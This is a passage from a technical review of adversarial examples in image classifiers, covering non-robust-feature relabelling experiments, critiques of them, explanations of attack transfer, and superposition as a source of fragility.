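Visible features can still help a new network when the labels are random. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the attacker can change by 0.1. Half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them before the attack. Perturbing them all towards "cat" raises the average to 0.1. A new network could learn from this slight difference to rely on the visible feature, and would then classify every ordinary cat and dog correctly.

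Under the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog and has a feature value of −0.9 after the perturbation. A network that relies on this feature will therefore misclassify ordinary images, so this kind of leakage can only lower the score.

The two invented cues show how a network can still succeed. After the perturbation and the swap of labels, pictures labelled "cat" are trucks with an average of −0.98 on cue A and +0.01 on cue B. The best classifier for these pictures is −0.98A + 400B. On ordinary images, cue A now favours the wrong class and cue B the right one, but B has the larger effect, and the classifier is right 91 per cent of the time. Goh's mixture of cue A with a useless quantity would fail this test, because the perturbation would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect cue A with the wrong class.

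As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the same CIFAR-10 training sets with a robust model in place of the standard one. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary test images for which the new network gave the wrong label that the fixed rule prescribes:

| Model used for the perturbations | Random labels, correct | Fixed rule, correct | Fixed rule, rule's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3 | 43.7 | 16.2 |
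| Robust | 25.2 | 5.8 | 65.5 |

With perturbations from the robust model, the new network mostly learned the rule, giving the class that follows the visible one in the list. With perturbations from the standard model, correct answers outnumbered the rule's answers by almost three to one, even though the visible content predicted the training labels perfectly. The network must therefore have given considerable weight to the non-robust features. It also used the visible ones, and 40 per cent of its answers were neither correct nor those given by the rule.

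*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a variant in which the training set contained no cat pictures. The trained network could still recognise ordinary cats, presumably because pictures of another class had been perturbed towards "cat". It failed on frogs; the missing cat pictures were the ones that would have been labelled "frog". The network tended to call ordinary frogs "truck", the label on the altered frog pictures, so it had evidently learned from the visible frogs as well as from the perturbations.

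### Why a perturbation would contain information about a class

An attacker computes a perturbation from one network and one image, so it is not obvious why the result should contain anything general about cats. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved why for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and two classes, and its training images are nearly orthogonal: multiplying two of them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives a total close to zero. After long training, such a network separates the classes in the same way as a single weighted sum, and the weights of that sum are themselves a blend of the training images. The most effective perturbation towards class *y*′ is then

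$$\eta=\varepsilon\,y'\,\frac{\sum_{k}\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_{k}\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|},$$

where *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are the training images and their labels and every λₖ is positive. A perturbation towards "cat" is a faint mixture of all the cat pictures minus all the truck pictures. It looks like noise because so many pictures overlap in it.

When a second network trains on the relabelled images, both the visible content and the perturbations influence it. If the labels are random, the influence of the visible content largely cancels out, while the perturbations all push in a consistent direction. For a test image that slightly resembles all *N* training images, the effect of the visible content is proportional to 1/*N* and that of the perturbations to 1/√*N*, so the perturbations have the larger effect when *N* is large enough. This may not hold for a test image that closely resembles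 a few of the training images.

Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure random noise. A network trained on this noise could classify real images without having seen any, and the noise had no visible content that could leak information about the classes. However, their analysis of the fixed rule also assumes that standard classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was meant to establish. A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drops the requirement that the images be nearly orthogonal and proves a similar result for any data if the network is wide. Neither proof covers deep convolutional networks.

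### A reason for transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks come to resemble one another. Ilyas and colleagues add that networks trained on the same kind of photographs tend to learn the same predictive signals, including the fragile ones, so a perturbation that reverses a signal for one network will often reverse it for another.

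They tested this by training networks of five different designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made using a ResNet-50. A design that does well on ordinary photographs after this training must be good at picking up the features that the ResNet-50 uses. If shared features cause transfer, adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 should also be more likely to fool normally trained networks of that design. Across the five designs, those with higher test accuracy were more susceptible to transfer. The relationship also held when the researchers counted only cases in which the second network gave the wrong answer the attacker intended. This is a harder test, because a perturbation can cause some mistake just by damaging the image.

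Five designs is a small sample, and they differ in more than their ability to learn these features. An experiment by Preetum Nakkiran supports the same link using perturbations that do not transfer. He made perturbations that fooled one network but not others with the same design and training, and new networks learned almost nothing from them. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, test accuracy was 11.3 per cent with random labels and 7.8 per cent with the fixed rule, about the level of guessing. However, the existence of such perturbations means that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features.

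### The geometry of the data and the attacker's ruler

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a mathematical model in which both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with opposite averages and the same spread:

$$y=\pm1\ \text{with equal probability},\qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*).$$

The vector μ∗ contains the averages for one class, and the matrix Σ∗ contains the squared spread in each direction. Standard training estimates both from examples, and the classifier then computes

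$$C(x)=\mathrm{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big).$$

Cues A and B fit this model, and the formula gives their weights of 1 and 400.

This classifier measures distance in spreads. A step of 0.02 is a fiftieth of a spread along cue A but four spreads along cue B, enough to move from a typical truck to a typical cat. The two steps use the same amount of the attacker's budget, because the budget limits plain distance in the image. In this model, the mismatch between the two measures makes the classifier vulnerable. Whether plain distance is the right measure depends on what people notice or care about, and the data don't settle that.

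One of the theorems makes the mismatch exact for an attacker who pays a price *C* for the size of the perturbation. The extra loss that this attacker can cause is proportional to

$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^{2}-1\right],$$

where σᵢ² is the squared spread in direction *i* and *C* is large enough to keep every denominator positive. For a given total of squared spreads, the sum is smallest when all directions have the same spread. With *C* = 2, squared spreads of 1 and 1 give a value of 6, while 1.4 and 0.6 give about 36, nearly all of it from the narrower direction.

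Robust training leaves the estimated averages unchanged but increases the estimated spreads:

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

As the perturbation budget grows, λ falls and the estimated spread widens, proportionally most in the narrow directions. For the two cues and a typical perturbation size of 0.02, λ is about 2,000. The estimated spread of cue A stays at about 1, but that of cue B rises from 0.005 to 0.025, which cuts its weight from 400 to 16. The new classifier is right on 87.6 per cent of ordinary images and 79.3 per cent after a shift of 0.02 in both cues. The standard classifier is right on 98.7 and 8.8 per cent respectively. A classifier using only cue A would do slightly better under attack than the new one, because this kind of training fits the distributions and does not directly minimise mistakes.

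The model also offers an explanation for why robust models' gradients look more meaningful to people. In the worst case, the robust classifier's weights align more closely with the line between the two class averages. For cues A and B, the angle between the weights and that line falls only from 89 to 86 degrees.

Robust classifiers are not always less accurate, even in such simple settings. Ilyas and colleagues give another example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate and fragile one instead. Results for Gaussian data may also not apply to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that, for a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier trained on data altered by an arbitrarily strong attacker can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary data, but nothing similar happens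 with the photographs in CIFAR-10.

### How far the information reaches

The patterns the networks learned from the relabelled images also occur in test photographs that neither network had trained on, so they are not just accidents of one training set. Because researchers had used the CIFAR-10 test images so often, Ilyas and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10.1, a newer and somewhat different test set. The network trained with random labels scored 55 per cent on it, and the one trained with the fixed rule scored 44 per cent.

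The patterns may come from the background, like the hummingbird feeder, or from the way someone took and processed the picture, rather than from the cats or trucks themselves. Engstrom and colleagues mention a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels other green pictures "frog". A second network trained on those labels will learn the same association and do better than chance on real frog photographs. Nobody had identified the source of the faint patterns in the relabelling experiment, so nobody could predict where they would stop working.

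How useful a pattern is may also depend on how a network learns. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 argument by Li and colleagues that non-robust features are useful only to networks that learn from labels.

A feature that helps on average can still mislead on particular images. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard model alone was right on 10.0 per cent of them, and the robust model alone on 4.3 per cent. The researchers attribute the standard model's failures on that 4.3 per cent to non-robust cues that point to the wrong class. That is probably too strong, since any two networks will disagree on some images for many reasons. The set of images that only the robust model got right was also unstable, as cropping 2 per cent from the edges of the photographs removed 738 of its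 2,140 images and added 873 others. Across networks of different designs, two such sets typically shared less than 15 per cent of their combined images, so whether a photograph misleads a standard model depends a good deal on the model.

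## Patterns in the data or errors of one network

The relabelling experiments show that some perturbations change patterns that predict the label in new photographs, but they don't show how many perturbations do this. Others may exploit an error that one network happened to make in training and that another network trained on the same images would not repeat. Crawford and colleagues call images with this kind of perturbation "adversarial bugs". A person who fails to see such an error misses no information about cats or trucks.

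### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made such perturbations on purpose. An ordinary attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and blueness is a real cue. To keep real cues out, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks of the same design (ResNet-18) from different random starting points. The attack then minimised the sum of two losses:

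$$L(f,\,x,\,y_{\text{target}})\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x,\,y).$$

The first term is small when the attacked network *f* gives the wrong answer, and the second is small when the other ten networks still give the right one. A change that makes all the networks more likely to answer "plane" raises the second term, so the attack tends to avoid it.

Nakkiran tested the altered CIFAR-10 images on a freshly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, and then repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment with them. The figures are percentages, for a budget of 8/255:

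| | Ordinary attack | Attack using ten extra networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target answer | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| New network gives the target answer | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Network trained on relabelled images: correct label | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Network trained on relabelled images: rule's wrong label | 40.4 | 75.9 |

The special attack succeeded almost as often as the ordinary one, but its images fooled almost no new networks. A network trained on these images learned to match their visible content to the wrong labels and learned very little else.

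Such perturbations are easy to find partly because an attacker has many directions to choose from. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched 100 CIFAR-10 images for perturbations at right angles to one another that would each change the model's answer. For a standard model, they found about 50 per image before the changes became noticeable. The distance to a wrong answer also grew slowly and smoothly between these directions, which is evidence against the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. With so many directions available, an attack can plausibly avoid those to which other networks respond.

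In the original experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, correct answers outnumbered the rule's wrong ones by almost three to one. With Nakkiran's ordinary attack, the wrong ones led 40 to 24, but when Nakkiran limited the total change instead, correct answers led 33 to 27. How much a network relies on faint patterns rather than visible ones therefore depends on the details of the attack and the network.

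A network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made 10,000 images, each all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier that averages the pixels withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After training until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, a ResNet-18 changed its answer on almost every test image when the change was 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the training images, so the fragility probably came from memorising the wrong labels.

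Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They replied that they had meant to show only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing networks' errors would not be enough to end the vulnerability. They also took the failed relabelling experiment as further evidence that transfer comes from shared useful features. Both points are sound, but neither shows how common each kind of perturbation is.

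Nakkiran also complained that the definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous", because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that gives the same values on all real images. This objection is close to Goh's loophole and can be answered the same way, since the experiments do not depend on the definition.

### What else the relabelled images contain

When the labels are random, visible features can leak slightly into the perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten classes. Because the sums are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how far any perturbation could shift them. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten sums as input, and tested it on ordinary photographs. It classified 23.5 per cent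 of them correctly after training with random labels and 6.8 per cent after training with the fixed rule, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Goh compared the 23.5 per cent with a total of 88 per cent, which matches the restricted ImageNet result, not the CIFAR-10 network's 63.3 per cent. Measured against the CIFAR-10 score, visible features could account for at least a quarter of the network's margin over guessing, and a deep network could probably extract more from them than a linear one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that concern about such leakage was one reason they had built the fixed-rule set. Goh agreed that the fixed-rule result was stronger and found no leakage there.

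In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations were not necessary. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63 per cent accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7 per cent of the test images correctly. On this view, the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its answers, including its mistakes.

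Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying another network's features was exactly what they had proposed, and that the copy could do well on new photographs only if those features were useful. They pointed to Nakkiran's images, whose labels also agree with the attacked network's answers. A new network learns almost nothing useful from those images, so agreement with a trained network is not enough by itself.

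### Fragments of visible features

A pattern can really be in the data without being independent of the features people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of something a person would recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a piece looks meaningless by itself, and a small perturbation can erase or imitate it, but it is part of the animal. They call these features "entangled" with robust ones, and contrast them with dataset artifacts that have no connection to the animal.

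To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on images relabelled so that the networks should depend on non-robust features, then tested them on images rebuilt from a robust model, which should contain only robust features. A network that had learned only artifacts separate from the robust features could only guess. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels got 21 to 23 per cent right, and those trained with a fixed rule got 11 to 14 per cent. The second result, which leakage cannot inflate, is barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-rule networks reached 22 to 24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, a figure that assumes classes of equal size.

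The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate artifacts, but Crawford and colleagues later found non-robust features in rebuilt images of this kind. Some of the above-chance accuracy may therefore come from artifacts that survived the rebuilding. However, if faint patterns are pieces of visible ones, researchers should not expect to remove the faint patterns while keeping the visible ones.

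Another result from Springer and colleagues complicates the usual explanation of transfer. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 58.3 per cent of test images rebuilt from another standard model, but 79.9 per cent of those rebuilt from a model trained against very small adversarial changes (at most 1/16 in total). They explain that many different fragments predict "dog" about equally well, and that standard models differ in which fragments they learn, but all models learn the larger pattern.

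If so, adversarial examples made for a slightly robust model should transfer better than those made for a standard one. They did, especially when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class. Source models trained with a perturbation budget of about 1/16 worked best, and the advantage shrank at larger budgets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that robust models are better sources of transferable attacks, both among convolutional networks and between them and transformers. If standard models all learned the same fragile patterns, a standard source should have done at least as well.

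### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed a stricter test of usefulness. A feature that captures something real, they argued, should help a network however it learns. They took images rebuilt from a standard model, whose labels look wrong to people, and images rebuilt from a robust one. On each set they trained networks in four ways:

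- **Supervised learning** uses the labels.
- **Contrastive learning** teaches a network to give similar internal numbers to differently cropped or coloured versions of one image.
- **Masked image modelling** teaches it to fill in hidden patches.
- **Diffusion** teaches it to remove noise.

The last three methods do not use labels, so the researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal numbers. They divided its accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original photographs.

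On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images from the robust model and 0.307 for images from the standard model. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratios for the robust model's images were 0.880 with supervised learning and 0.861 with diffusion, while those for the standard model's images were 0.645 and 0.141. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker stamps on training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

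These results are evidence against the idea that non-robust features are general-purpose information about images. But the features do predict labels in new photographs, as supervised learning on the same images again showed. The comparison with backdoors fails here, because nobody has added anything to the ordinary test images.

The comparison between the two sets is also uneven. An image rebuilt from a standard model mostly shows the random picture it started from, such as a truck, even though its label is "cat". Training a network to fill in patches or remove noise rewards representing the truck much more than keeping a faint trace of "cat". A low score may therefore reflect how faint the pattern is beside the visible content rather than whether it is real. However, Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and found that these were no more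 useful to other methods.

### Sorting attacks with other networks

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks change features in the data and how often they exploit errors of one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design, data and method but different random starting weights. They then compared the average output of these four on the original image *x* and on the altered image *x*′:

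$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}.$$

*f̃* is the average of the four lists of class probabilities, and *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical lists and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and those of the target class. A score of 1 means the alteration changed the four networks' average output as much as replacing a cat with a truck would. A score near 0 means their average output hardly changed, although the attacked network changed its answer.

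Suppose the four networks give ordinary cats a 95 per cent probability of "cat" and ordinary trucks 5 per cent. An altered cat that they still call "cat" with 90 per cent probability scores about 0.10. If they are evenly split between "cat" and "truck", it scores about 0.54.

The researchers attacked a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at four budgets and scored only the attacks that succeeded. The figures are percentages:

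| | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy under attack | 66.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4 | 32.3 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 |

At the weakest budget, nearly two-thirds of the successful attacks hardly affected the other networks, but at 8/255 almost none were this specific. If these figures carry over to the bird photographs, in which people almost always missed changes of 1/255, the attacks that are hardest to see are also most often specific to one network.

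Such errors may still matter at larger budgets, despite the fall towards zero. An attack keeps pushing towards the target class until its steps run out, and with a larger budget it will also change features that other networks use. The score reflects how the other networks react to those changes, even if the attacked network would have failed without them.

The mix was different for robust models. At 8/255, the usual budget, 36.6 per cent of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored below 0.10. The share fell to 3.5 per cent only at 32/255, where the change to the image is plainly visible. Adversarial training thus made both kinds of attack harder, but many of those that still succeeded at the usual budget were specific to one network.

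#### Two tests of the distinction

Training had included random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, so the network should have learned features that survive these changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same changes to images altered with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent went back to the correct label. Nakkiran's images evidently depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, which is consistent with an error of one network. However, the attack also has to satisfy two conflicting demands, which may leave its images only just inside the wrong class, and that alone could explain why these changes alter their label.

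Sharpness-aware minimisation provides better evidence that there are two weaknesses, because it removed many errors specific to one network without making the features shared with other networks more robust. This training method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. Under attacks of size 1/255, it raised accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent and cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1 to 0.5 per cent. But the smallest change that would alter the shared features remained at about 3/255 on average, the same as for ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

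#### Images that were supposed to be robust

Crawford and colleagues used the same measure to find that images rebuilt from a robust model still contain non-robust features. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, more than 90 per cent of successful attacks on a network trained on such images scored above 0.10. This weakens the argument of Li and colleagues, who took the vulnerability of such networks as a sign that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

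To check the finding, Crawford and colleagues used this network to rebuild the images a second time. If the network had learned the robust model's features, the second set should have shown the labelled objects, as the first had. Instead, those images looked mostly like the random starting pictures, as images rebuilt from a standard model do. The researchers conclude that the features depend on how a network processes the images as well as on the data.

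### Whether agreement comes from the data

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their measure, which treats agreement between networks as a sign of a feature in the data. The intuition behind the measure is common. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, which is surprising if they exploit a model's random quirks. But Crawford's networks had the same design, images, labels and training procedure, and any of these could give them the same blind spot.

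Some of the agreement between networks comes from their shared design. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) mapped which regions of image space networks assign to each class. Repeated runs of one design gave very similar maps, and changing the design visibly altered them. Crawford and colleagues cite this work in support of their measure, but it also shows the effect of design. Mądry and colleagues had tested transfer only between networks of the same design because they thought it likely to be highest there, and *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites a 2018 study that found more transfer between similar designs.

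Networks can also disagree about patterns that are in the data. Somepalli and colleagues found that the similarity between runs depends strongly on the network's width, or the number of filters per layer. Very narrow and very wide networks repeated their maps closely, but some in between did not. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reduced transfer by training networks to extract less correlated features. Transfer does not depend only on what two networks share, however. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) identified two main factors, the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the network used to make the attack.

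Still, a quirk of one design cannot explain all the agreement. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks transferred well between three different convolutional designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s when only one had used labels. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to a wrong answer and the curvature of the decision boundary much more than the design did, although their main comparison covered only two ResNet variants. Four networks that all learned from labels in the same way may therefore share a bias from this kind of learning, and an ensemble with several designs would not expose it.

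Relabelling tests more directly than agreement whether an attack uses a real pattern. If all networks of some kind overreact to a pattern that never occurs in photographs, an attack using it will transfer and score highly on Crawford's measure, but training on the relabelled images will not help a network classify real photographs. An attack using a real pattern that only the attacked network had learned would score near zero, though training on the relabelled images could still help a new network. Crawford and colleagues ran the relabelling test on ordinary adversarial images and on deliberately non-transferring ones, and the results matched their measure. They did not run it separately on ordinary attacks with low and high scores, so their percentages are direct evidence of how often networks of one design agree, but only indirect evidence of how often an attack uses a real pattern.

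## Interference between features that share neurons

Networks may also be fragile because of how they store features. A layer can store more features than it has units (neurons), which is called superposition. Two features can then overlap, so that a change in one can affect later layers as a change in the other would, even if every feature tracks something real in the image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks.

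### More directions than dimensions

The responses of a layer's units form a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Elhage and colleagues think of each feature as a direction in this space. More fur in the picture moves the point along the "fur" direction. A later layer reads off the amount of fur with a weighted sum, using the numbers of that direction as weights. If the directions *v* have length 1 and the features have strengths *a*, the reading for feature *j* is

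$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. A feature adds nothing to it if its direction is perpendicular to that of feature *j*. But in 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so if a layer of 20 units stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap.

The overlaps can be small. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.22 in 20 dimensions, 0.11 in 80 and 0.03 in 1,000. An overlap also has no effect while the other feature is inactive. Suppose a layer stores 400 features besides *j*, each active in 1% of images and each overlapping *j* by 0.1. About four are active in a typical image, and at full strength they shift the reading for *j* by at most 0.4, usually less because some raise it and others lower it. The network can remove much of this interference by subtracting a small amount,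 say 0.2, and setting negative results to zero. A false reading of 0.2 then becomes 0, while a true reading of 1 becomes 0.8.

A single unit can even store two features, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one, if they are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with a step that sets negative numbers to zero can recover both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough. Without that step, at least half of the variation in each feature remains unexplained.

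Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often active stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them, with overlap. The researchers suspect that larger networks do the same, but they say it is very unclear how far the results generalize.

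### How an attack uses the overlaps

Ordinary images activate few features at once, but an attacker can slightly change every feature. In the example, the attacker wants to raise the reading for the target feature, *j*, and is limited to a total change of 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes. Moving each of the 400 other features by 0.025, up or down to match the sign of its overlap with *j*, reaches this limit exactly. Each change adds only 0.0025 to the reading, but together they add 1.0.

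| Strategy | Change to target | Change to each other feature | Shift in the target's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change the others only | 0 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| Best mixture | 0.224 | 0.022 | 1.12 |

Moving the other features is twice as effective as using the whole budget on the target. With random signs, the same 400 changes would typically shift the reading by only 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels, but here the many small weights come from packing features into too few dimensions. If the directions are spread evenly, the best mixture beats a direct attack by a factor equal to the square root of the number of features per dimension, which is about 2.2 for five features per dimension. The example assumes that the attacker can adjust each feature separately and equally easily. A real attacker can only change pixels,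 and some features may be much harder to shift than others.

These overlaps may also explain why perturbations look like noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that an attack changes many features related only by their overlap with its target. A perturbation towards "cat" might contain traces of wheels, brickwork and hundreds of other features. Each could be meaningful to a person at full strength, but the mixture would not be. Gorton and Lewis did not test this by separating a real perturbation into its features.

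Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in their small networks, using attacks a tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They say more data might not help, because even with unlimited examples the network does best by letting rare features overlap. This weakness therefore differs from the one in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, where the network became fragile by memorising wrong labels. Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

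### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

Gorton and Lewis trained similar networks, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and intervened in both directions. To change superposition, they trained 30 networks that differed in how often the features were active. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. This also changed the data the networks were tested on, but the researchers argue that this should have made the effect look smaller.

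To change robustness, Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard networks trained on equally rare features. In the pair they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large in the standard network.

The number of features per dimension did not fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

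### Looking for features with a sparse autoencoder

In these small networks, researchers choose the features themselves and can read the overlaps from the weights. In a network trained on photographs, nobody has a list of the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover them. It takes the list *x* of a layer's responses, converts it into a much longer list *z* in which most numbers are zero, and then rebuilds *x* as a sum of learned directions *d*, each multiplied by its number in *z*. One common version keeps the following loss as low as possible:

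$$\Big\|x-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises using many features at once. Another version keeps the *k* largest numbers in *z* and sets the rest to zero. If the method works, each direction corresponds to one feature of the original network. But it may split one feature into several directions or produce directions that the network does not use.

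Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, one standard and the others adversarially trained with different budgets. When the autoencoders could use the same number of features at a time, they rebuilt the responses of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis conclude that these networks had less superposition, since fewer and less crowded features should be easier to recover. They could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that most of the variation in a robust network's responses lies along a few directions, which would make the responses easier to rebuild however much the features overlap. Shi and colleagues note that such alternatives remain untested. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18, so they could not test whether it affects robustness there.

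The attacks did activate more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, one altered by a single-step attack activated 128, and one altered by an attack of many small steps activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work through many overlapping features, but the increase may also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more features to describe an unfamiliar pattern of responses.

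### Overlap between classes

Stevinson and colleagues didn't need an autoencoder because they studied the last layer of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. Their simplest task has one group of inputs per class, and the correct answer is the class whose group has the largest total. The network must compress all the inputs into a few dimensions and then compute a score for each class. Because the rule is known, they could check whether an attack had caused the network to make a mistake or had changed the correct answer.

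For a network without nonlinear steps, they proved that the most effective perturbation for moving an input from class *s* to class *t* is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

where *W*ₑ contains the weights that squeeze the inputs and *w* is a class's direction. An input from an unrelated third class takes part in the attack if its own direction overlaps with the difference between *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ. Perturbations found by an ordinary attack matched this formula closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random directions score about 0. Such a match is to be expected, since an ordinary attack follows the gradient, and in a network like this the gradient is built from the same differences. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

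Changing the number of classes per dimension is a better test. The figures are the percentage of inputs classified correctly under attack:

| Size of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

In a separate test with one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. But having more classes might have given the attacker more to exploit, whether or not the classes overlapped. To check the role of overlap, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

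The experiments also suggest that attacks transfer between separately trained networks when correlations in the data lead the networks to arrange the classes in the same way. When inputs from different classes were active independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33 per cent transferred. When the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to be active together, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98 per cent transferred.

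#### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer to image classifiers just before the class scores. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". To see how common such side effects were, they compared each perturbation's push towards every class with the push that the overlaps in the last layer would predict. They left out the original class and the wrong answer, which would have inflated the correlation. These are the results for transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a budget of 2/255:

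| Width of the added layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

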